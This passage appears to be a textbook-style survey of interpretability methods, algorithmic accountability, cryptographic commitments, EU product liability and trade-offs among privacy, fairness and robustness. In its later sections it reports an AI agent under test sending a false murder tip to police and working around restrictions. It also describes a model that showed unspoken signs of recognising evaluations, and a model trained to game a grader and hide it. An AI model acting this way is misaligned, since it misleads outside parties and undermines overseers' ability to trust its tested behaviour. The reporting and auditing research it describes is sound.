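In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret, the people affected may lack the expertise to understand it, or the model's scale and form may prevent even experts from understanding it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contrasts such models with ordinary software, which does something because a person programmed it to.

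Algorithm design can change a model's scale and form, and a simpler model takes less expertise to understand, but its owner can still keep it secret. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial system, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people could apparently understand COMPAS if its owner published it. Meta's Llama models have the opposite problem, because anyone can download the parameters but nobody can understand the models just by reading them. A company could therefore get a high disclosure score for a model that no one understands.

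### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models, whose actual calculations people can follow, rather than use opaque models and explain them afterwards.

An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model can't match the original in every case, because if it did, people could use it instead. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

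Agreement also doesn't show that two models work in the same way. The news organisation ProPublica built a model that imitated COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in these data, so an imitation can use race even if the original uses only the other two. (COMPAS could still treat racial groups unequally through those correlations.)

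Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog. One explains why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute, but the two maps look almost the same.

Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" goes too far, because an incomplete explanation can be both true and useful. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained was responding to the word "portable" in some X-rays, which identified the type of machine. A map highlighting the word would not fully explain the network, but it would reveal the fault, and Rudin accepts that an explanation could have done this.

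Rudin also argues that avoiding opaque models often sacrifices little accuracy. The claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. It rests on the Rashomon set, the collection of models that score almost as well as the best one. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. This makes it plausible that accurate interpretable models are common, but it doesn't prove that one exists for any particular problem.

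### How a scoring rule works

Rudin gives an example of a rule that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| Any prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
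|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, so the predicted risk is 73.1%. If a clerk typed 3 arrests instead of 1, the correct score is 1 and the risk is 50%. The defendant can find this error by working out the score by hand. A judge can also see that the rule leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and take that into account separately.

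A learning algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the items and the points. It solves

$$\min_{b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\,(b\cdot x_i)}\big)+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of nonzero }b_j)$$

where each $b_j$ is a whole number of points from −10 to 10, $x_i$ lists person i's answers, and $y_i$ is 1 for an arrest and −1 otherwise. The first part is the logistic loss. The second charges a price λ for each item, so if λ is 0.01, an extra item must reduce the loss by at least 0.01 to earn its place.

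Ordinary gradient descent cannot solve this problem because the points must be whole numbers. With 20 candidate items, there are 21²⁰ (about 3 × 10²⁶) possible rules. RiskSLIM uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and can find a best or nearly best rule within minutes for a moderate number of items.

An additive model is more flexible. It replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input and adds up the results:

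$$\text{log-odds}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

Here β₀ is a constant, and $f_1$ might show how risk changes with age. People can inspect each curve separately, though this becomes tedious with hundreds of them.

### How often do simple models match complex ones?

Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules that a learning algorithm produced. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives.

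Clerks also have many more chances to make a mistake with COMPAS. If they enter 1% of factors wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain an error, compared with 5% of forms with five. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that three rules can match the best learned model. Rudin's better evidence comes from studies of many types of crime, where interpretable methods were about as accurate as standard machine learning.

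Two other comparisons support the argument:

- In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting its results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions.
- A 2018 competition on credit risk asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

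Rudin worked on both the grid project and the additive model, and may well be better than most developers at building such models. A small difference in accuracy can also matter. If a hospital system screens 100,000 people, a difference of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong results.

The claim that accurate models don't have to be opaque is harder to defend for images, because a short list of pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. Rudin's collaborators built networks that compare parts of a photograph with typical parts of training images, such as the head of a certain species of sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A bird expert can see which parts the network matched, but how it computes each similarity is still hard to follow.

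Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. Under this proposal, the scan company could not sell its neural network, because its eight-item scoring rule is also 94% accurate. A weaker proposal would only require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least make developers try them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) asserts that most people who use machine learning never try interpretable methods.

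### Training neural networks to be readable

A concept bottleneck makes a network pass its information through concepts that people have named. The scan company could train one network to estimate eight features of a scan, such as how irregular a shadow's edge is, and a second, very simple model to predict disease from those eight numbers alone:

$$\hat c=h(x)\qquad\qquad \hat y=g(\hat c)$$

Here x is the scan, h is the network, ĉ is the list of features, g is the simple model and ŷ is the predicted probability. The loss penalises wrong features as well as wrong diagnoses. A radiologist who thinks the edge is smooth can correct that feature's value and see how the prediction changes.

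This takes a lot of labelling, since marking eight features on each of 80,000 scans means 640,000 extra judgements. Accuracy will fall if the disease has a sign missing from the list, and the step from pixels to features is as opaque as before. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to language models by building in a concept module. It fits curves relating performance to computing power, to test how much the module reduces performance and whether interpretability improves with more training.

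Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the connections inside the network instead. Working at OpenAI, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on computer code. In symbols, they solved

$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\theta\rVert_0\le k$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ is the number of parameters that are not zero. After each training step, the algorithm kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

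The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same training loss. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the models depended on it.

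The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Understanding a circuit also let the team predict mistakes. One model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Because this average should shrink as a list gets longer, the team predicted that the model would start to close long nested lists wrongly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A test of average accuracy could easily have missed this.

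Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as ordinary models of the same capability. If energy rose in proportion, the scan company's 900 kWh training run would use 90,000 to 900,000 kWh. Explaining each circuit also took a researcher about a day, even though the team had chosen tasks that looked easy to explain. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

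Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to read than smaller ones, but the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes that limit as a challenge. Progress since then has been in explaining the models in finer detail. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

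### Reading an ordinary network after training

Developers can instead train an ordinary network and study it afterwards. As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers long thought single neurons were the wrong unit to study because many respond to several unrelated things, so they trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to break activations into simpler features.

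Some recent work suggests that neurons are easier to read than this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a book of the Bible and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

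In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results apply to their unpublished designs. If they do, there is less reason to use sparse training. But even a model with readable neurons is still far from readable as a whole, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

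A newer approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic does this with two language models. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a few short passages of text, and a reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the average error:

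$$\min_{V,R}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h-R(V(h))\big\rVert^2$$

If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in activations. But the objective has no term for whether the text is true or even readable, so the team first trained both models on written summaries to give them a sensible starting point.

The translations have already helped find a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it produced any Russian. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

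The translations also contain false statements. For instance, one might name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the translations of several neighbouring tokens. Using the method on a long document takes a lot of computation. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so translating 10,000 tokens would produce about five million tokens of explanation.

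Rudin's objection applies here, because the verbaliser is a second opaque model that might describe things the first one does not contain. But it works from the first model's internal activity, not only from its answers. The team could test some explanations by changing them. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, converted the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

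In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand models fully and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

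### Is a well-tested model good enough?

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work because trials show the drugs are effective. One could argue that a model with good test results needs no explanation either. This seems right for low-stakes uses, and even for diagnosis, a tested opaque model is better than a readable one that misses more disease.

But a test covers only the conditions someone thought to include, so it can miss a shortcut like the one the pneumonia network used. A test of average accuracy also doesn't help a patient find out whether a particular result is one of the model's mistakes.

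Language models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude's activations during 16 evaluations for signs that it thought it was being tested. In ten of the evaluations, these signs appeared in more than 5% of cases, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested. The team warns against treating these percentages as measurements of what the model believed, but the results are a reason not to rely on observed behaviour alone.

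There is reasonable evidence that understanding a model helps the people who build or inspect it. The New York team used its interpretable models to correct its data. Anthropic had AI agents investigate a model it had trained to exploit a grader's known biases and to conceal this. Agents that could read translations of the model's activations found the underlying cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not help. The translations also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but made no difference to agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, because those agents quickly found the documents that had taught the model about the biases. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. But neurons usually did worse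 at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which need no explanation to work.

None of this shows that a doctor or judge makes better decisions after reading an explanation. That is difficult to measure, because total errors can fall even as people accept more of a model's mistakes. Suppose the scan company's model is right about 940 of 1,000 scans, and doctors accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They then make 124 errors: 94 from rejecting right answers and 30 from accepting wrong ones. Now suppose explanations make the model more persuasive, so that doctors accept 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Their total errors fall to 89, but they accept 42 wrong answers instead of 30. Doctors who accepted every answer without reading anything would make only 60 errors. To find out whether explanations help doctors judge the model's answers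 or only make them more likely to agree, the company would have to show explanations to some doctors and not others, and count both kinds of error separately.

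## Who answers when a learned system does harm?

Suppose a doctor accepts a wrong answer from a scan company's model, and a patient's tumour goes untreated for a year. An explanation of the model's output might show the patient what went wrong, but it would not settle who has to apologise, pay for the extra treatment or fix the model.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, build on a definition of accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens. In it, an actor has an enforceable duty to explain itself to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an injured person, which can question and judge the actor and perhaps impose a penalty. Anyone who sets up such an arrangement has to settle four things. The scan company might settle them like this:

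- Who is accountable? The company, through a medical director whom the contract names.
- For what? Missed diseases and false alarms.
- To whom? The patient, the hospital and the regulator.
- Under which circumstances? After any complaint, the company explains the result within 14 days, and it pays compensation if it broke its own limits.

Transparency can help with accountability but does not replace it. Meta publishes the parameters of its Llama models, but that does not by itself oblige Meta to answer to someone harmed by a product built on them. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) cites a similar point by the security expert Bruce Schneier, that publishing open-source code improves security only if people study it for flaws and developers fix them.

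Blame for a harm belongs to whoever caused it by doing something wrong, who may not be the person who has to answer for it. If an engineer makes a mistake, a chief executive who did nothing wrong may have to answer for it, and the engineer may never have to. Legal liability is a duty to compensate the victim, and an insurer can pay a claim in full without anyone explaining what happened.

### Four barriers

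In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The 2022 paper, which she co-wrote, argues that machine learning makes all four worse.

The barrier of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who caused a failure. Software already had this problem because companies build programs from other companies' parts. A learned model adds people who choose the data, define the task, label examples, pick among trained models and monitor the result. Many developers also start from a model that someone else trained for general use. If the scan company did this and its product failed on portable scanners, the fault might lie with the original developer for not stating the model's limits, or with the company for not testing them. Cooper and colleagues regard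 tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

Nissenbaum's second barrier is treating "bugs" as inevitable, so that nobody has to answer for them. Learned models make this excuse more believable because some error is unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy, the same as the scan company's model. Its developers can call every wrong diagnosis an expected error as long as the detector performs as promised. If it does worse, they can call the shortfall a bug, even though the cause may be that they never tested it on the right patients.

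People can also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a bullet for a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal role but has no intentions. With learned models, people may blame an unlucky random seed, but someone decided to train one copy and sell it without checking copies trained with other seeds.

A company can also use a mathematical guarantee as a scapegoat. If the scan company promises to miss at most 5% of diseased patients, and hospitals use its model on 10,000 people with the disease, it can miss 500 of them and say it kept its promise. The limit is still worth having, because without one the company could call any number of missed diseases normal. But the company should have to justify its choice of 5% and explain individual errors to the patients concerned.

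The last barrier is ownership without liability, where companies claim strong rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does. Cooper and colleagues give newer examples. Some companies refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy. Others blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

The paper argues from concepts and examples, and does not measure how often no one is held responsible for harm. It also finds reason for optimism in the response to unfair predictions. Many computer scientists developed algorithms to correct for biased data rather than dismissing the unfairness as unavoidable, and it became harder for a developer to call it nobody's fault.

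### What design can supply

Accountability cannot be a term in a loss function. Let A be 1 if some party must answer for the model and 0 if nobody must. A designer could try to train the model with

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda\,(1-A)$$

but A depends on contracts, laws and staff, not on θ. The extra term therefore adds the same amount to the loss of every model, and training returns the model it would have returned anyway. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" for a related reason, which is that only people and organisations can owe anyone an answer.

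Designers can still make it easier to hold those people to account. The most useful thing they can build in is a set of records:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Source of each training scan, and who labelled it | Did the error start in the data? |
| Code version, settings and random seed | Can someone else reproduce the model? |
| Test results for every candidate, and who approved the release | What did the company know, and who decided? |
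| Model version, output and alarm threshold for each patient's scan | What did the hospital see? |
| The doctor's decision and any later correction | Did the doctor follow the model? |

Records of three million scans a year would fill only three gigabytes at one kilobyte per entry, assuming that hospitals store the scans themselves. Reproducing the training run, however, would take another 900 kWh. Even with the same seed, graphics processors may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences can produce slightly different parameters. If the company saves the model at intervals, an auditor can repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training and avoid most of the energy use.

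Cooper and colleagues recommend auditing each stage of development, not only the finished system, to help connect a harm to the decision that led to it. A named person also has to be responsible for reading the audit records and acting on them. If the system reads medical scans, a patient needs some way to use those records, such as a right to have a radiologist read the scan again, and a fund or insurance policy that pays if the first result was wrong.

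### Proving that a rule was applied

Records are less useful if the company can alter them or refuses to show anyone the model. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) propose a solution to both problems. They argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, since code can be hard to analyse and the published version may not be the one in use. They first want to establish procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker fixed the rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

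Applied to the scan company, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Before using the model, the company publishes a commitment to it, a short string $c=H(\theta,r)$. Here H is a cryptographic hash function and r is a secret random number. The string reveals nothing useful about θ, but the company cannot later find a different model that fits it.
2. The model processes a patient's scan x and returns y. The company records a commitment to the scan as well.
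3. The company produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that it knows some θ and r for which $c=H(\theta,r)$ and $y=f_\theta(x)$, and reveals nothing more about them.
4. The patient, or someone acting for them, checks the proof using c, x and y.

If the company had secretly used a cheaper model for some hospitals, it could not produce a valid proof for their patients. For decisions that involve chance, such as the US visa lottery, the official must also commit to the random numbers in advance, or the official could keep drawing until the preferred people won. Mixing in a public random number that nobody could have predicted prevents the official from choosing numbers at the start that favor certain people.

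The proof shows that y came from the committed model, but not that the model is any good. A model that misses half of all tumours can pass every check. The proof also doesn't establish that the scan belongs to the right patient. Kroll and colleagues accept that regularity is only a start, and suggest designing systems so that their owners can prove further properties, such as forms of fairness.

Computing these proofs for neural networks is slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) cut the time for GPT-2, a far smaller model, to under 25 seconds. Without a proof, such a run takes a small fraction of a second.

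Proving how a model was trained is harder still, because the proof has to cover every update. Such a proof would be valuable because it could show that a company added the noise that differential privacy requires. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images. Checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds. At 15 minutes per step, proving the roughly 94,500 steps of the Camelyon17 training run described earlier would take one machine about 2.7 years, and those steps used batches twice as large. Newer systems may well be faster, but they would need to be hundreds of times faster to make such proofs routine.

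Most companies could get much of the benefit without zero-knowledge proofs. Publishing the commitment takes almost no effort. A court or auditor with confidential access to the model can then check that it matches c and rerun it on a sample of logged scans. If the company had altered 1% of its results, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Rerunning those scans would take about 90 Wh. The slow proofs are worth using mainly when the two sides cannot agree on anyone to trust with the model.

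### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Good records do not help if nobody reads them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was testing the model by having it make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

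In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

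The harm was small. The tip was marked as spam, and the police never forwarded it to investigators. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and stopped the test that day. It notified the police nine days later, on 7 October, and said that it did so as soon as its technical review was complete.

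The record that revealed the tip had therefore existed since July. Anthropic had begun reviewing old transcripts that month, but it started with cybersecurity tests and left the tests it considered lower-risk until last. The volume of transcripts was large. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched that many for an earlier investigation.

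A separate, much shorter log of actions that affect the outside world would probably have helped most. A transcript contains everything a model reads and writes, while this log would record only what the model sent to other organisations' websites. Ordinary software could have used it to raise an alert the first time a test submitted a form to a police department, without judging whether the text was true. Novaknown cites reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. A similar alert in May might have prevented the other 19.

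Other records would have helped less. The tip's name and contact fields were blank. If a line had identified Anthropic as the sender, the police would have known whom to call, but only if someone had opened the message. In the last nine days, the problem was responsibility more than records. A named person with a deadline for notifying outsiders could have told the police on 28 September that a false tip existed and sent the technical details later.

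Accountability should have been easy to establish in this case, because one company trained the model, wrote the test's instructions and held the logs. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described the incident and others like it, and said that it had notified each agency involved. It also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations. But the police could not have demanded an explanation of something they did not know about, and the report appeared because Anthropic decided to look and then to publish. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", a tendency of the model to work around a restriction instead of stopping. That may describe the model well, but people wrote the instructions that left form submissions open.

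### Liability in the European Union

A company may have to answer in court for harm its AI system causes, even if it would rather say nothing. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

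An injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. They do have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This could be almost impossible for a patient facing a neural network, so the directive helps in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds.
- If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
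- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut this.

These rules make it risky for a company to hide records. They may do less to make it create them, because a company can't disclose a log that never existed. A patient could then argue, however, that proof is excessively difficult. (The EU AI Act has separate logging rules for high-risk systems.) The directive also stops a company from using a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, which weakens Nissenbaum's fourth barrier.

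The "bugs" barrier remains in the definition of a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so one missed tumour does not prove that the scan company's model is defective. A court would have to decide what accuracy patients are entitled to expect. The company may also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence.

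The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. A privacy violation or discrimination is not enough on its own to support a claim. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim for a wider range of harms under national laws that require proof of fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People with claims that the directive does not cover still depend mostly on national law and on specific rules such as data protection law.

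### Would strict liability make designers count the costs?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Cooper and colleagues favour this when many people contributed to a harm, because victims do not have to work out whose mistake it was. They would place the liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which would give that party a strong reason to be careful.

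Suppose testing the scan company's model at a new hospital costs $200,000 and would prevent ten missed diseases, each causing $50,000 of harm. A company with no liability saves $200,000 by skipping the test. Under strict liability, skipping it costs the company $500,000 in compensation, so it runs the test. If patients had to prove carelessness, they would have to show that a careful company would have tested, and they might have trouble finding out what this company did.

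One objection to making developers liable is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does without being paid for all the good. Suppose a model finds 100 diseases that doctors would have missed, but misleads doctors into missing 20 that they would have found. If each diagnosis is worth $50,000 to the patient, patients gain $5 million and lose $1 million. If hospitals pay only $600,000 for the model, a company liable for the full $1 million would withdraw it unless it could raise the price, and hospitals may not have the budget for that. Withdrawal would leave patients $4 million worse off. This is a better reason for courts to be careful about how they define a defect than for leaving the 20 patients without compensation.

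Hospitals can also prevent harm, by training staff and checking that their scanners are suitable. If the company pays for all the harm, hospitals have less reason to do so. Contracts can partly solve this by letting the company recover money from a hospital that ignored its instructions. Such contracts are harder to arrange for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know who uses it or for what.

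Liability also has little effect beyond what a company can pay. A firm with $5 million in assets risks losing $5 million whether its model causes $5 million of harm or $50 million, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger harm. Compulsory insurance would help, particularly if insurers charged less for models with good test results and complete logs.

Even a well-designed liability rule would not cover some of the six harms. A patient with an untreated tumour can name the injury, the hospital and the product, but nobody can trace a particular flood or heatwave to the company's 900 kWh training run, and someone whose record leaks from a model may never learn the source. A tax or limit on emissions would deal with climate damage better than lawsuits, and a privacy guarantee before release would deal better with leaks.

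## What happens when the requirements conflict?

If the scan company trains its model with a privacy guarantee, the model will probably become less accurate, and the smallest hospital may lose the most. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) looks for such side effects among five aims: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and good estimates of uncertainty. For every pair of aims, it gives examples showing that a method for either one can harm the other. Because it deliberately concentrates on harm, it shows that conflicts are easy to find, but not how often methods cause them.

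Comparing finished models doesn't reveal much about what causes a conflict. Stanford HAI describes a 2024 test of 11 language models in which Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 out of 1 for avoiding toxic text, while Llama 2 7B scored 0.98. Different companies trained these models on different data, so the scores can't show whether robustness made Mistral's model more toxic. To predict a conflict, a designer needs to know what each defence changes in a model.

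### How one defence weakens another

Private training limits each scan's gradient and adds noise, and both steps affect small groups most. In the earlier example of a misleading shading pattern, a small hospital supplied 800 of the 80,000 training scans. For simplicity, the example assumes that all scans from the same hospital have the same gradient. Ordinary training stops when the model's reliance on the pattern reaches 0.92. At that point, each of the small hospital's scans pushes that reliance down with a gradient of 1.65, and each of the other scans pushes it up with a gradient of 0.017. The two effects balance because there are 99 times as many of the other scans.

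If private training clips gradients at 0.5, the small hospital's influence on training falls by more than two thirds, while the other hospitals' influence is unchanged. The balance point moves to a reliance of 0.97. The small hospital's loss rises from 0.96 to 1.06, and the large hospitals' loss stays at 0.20.

Noise makes this worse. A batch of 4,000 scans contains about 40 from the small hospital, and their clipped gradients add up to at most 20. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 is as large as the small hospital's maximum contribution, but only 1% of the other hospitals' maximum.

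Adversarial training can make it easier to find out whose scans a model was trained on. The model has to learn to classify every slightly altered copy of a training scan correctly, which takes more memorising and widens the gap between its behaviour on training scans and on new ones. An outsider could guess that a scan was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly, and that it wasn't otherwise. If the model is right on 99% of training scans and 94% of new ones, this method is right 52.5% of the time, given equal numbers of both. If adversarial training changes those figures to 97% and 77%, the method is right 60% of the time.

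Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, collected such interactions for seven defences and eight risks. They suggest that most of them come from overfitting, which means doing better on training data than on new data, and from memorising individual records. They then list factors that affect both, such as the amount of training data, the number of rare cases and the size of the model. If a defence raises a factor and that factor raises a risk, they expect the defence to raise the risk. Some of the resulting links are:

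| Defence | What it changes | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The model treats training records and new ones more differently | Outsiders can more easily tell who was in the data |
| Private training | Training records lie closer to the boundary between classes | Small alterations fool the model more easily |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | The model memorises some records from minorities | Outsiders can more easily tell that these people were in the data |
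| Explanations | Users learn where the boundary lies | Attackers can more easily fool or copy the model |

Removing vulnerable records doesn't solve the problem either. When developers delete the outliers a model has memorised and retrain it, the new model memorises other records, which then become easier to detect.

The scheme agrees with most of the published results, but Duddu and colleagues built it from the same literature, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. They also tested two predictions about combinations that nobody had studied, and report that both held. One was that training for equal treatment of groups makes it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's output, at least when the data have few attributes. When factors imply different outcomes, an expert has to judge which one matters most.

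Other conflicts don't depend on a theory about memorising. Adversarial training takes so much extra computation that the company's training run would use about 8,100 kWh, far above its limit of 500 kWh. Encryption also adds computation. If a hospital explains a diagnosis by showing the training scans that most influenced it, the explanation discloses other patients' records.

### What experiments have found

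Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, trained image classifiers on four datasets for recognising gender. They applied methods meant to improve one property and measured the effect on the others:

| Method | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | Privacy | Explainability, fairness, accuracy |
| Fairness training | Fairness, but only in the most biased models | In other models, fairness, explainability and robustness |
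| Local gradient alignment, which keeps gradients similar for nearly identical images | Explainability, robustness | Fairness, privacy, accuracy |
| Data augmentation | Robustness, explainability, accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

In one experiment, no method improved fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness together. According to Stanford HAI, private training cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points, but that was the worst result among many settings and is a poor guide to what a careful developer would lose. The experiment tried each kind of method separately, so it did not test whether a good combination could improve all four.

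*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divided 4,320 brain scans among 50 simulated hospitals that trained a shared model without pooling their data. In one version, some hospitals had 80% Alzheimer's scans and others had 80% healthy ones. Stanford HAI, citing a longer version of the paper, reports that stronger differential privacy cut diagnostic accuracy by 14.8 points. The effect was worse at hospitals with less data, where missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%.

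Hospitals in this experiment averaged only 86 scans each, so the noise was large relative to each hospital's contribution. Hospitals with thousands of scans should lose less accuracy. Accuracy also depends on how the developer adds noise. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), which also covers Alzheimer's scans, adapted the amount of noise during training and gained 5–7 points of accuracy over fixed noise under equivalent privacy constraints.

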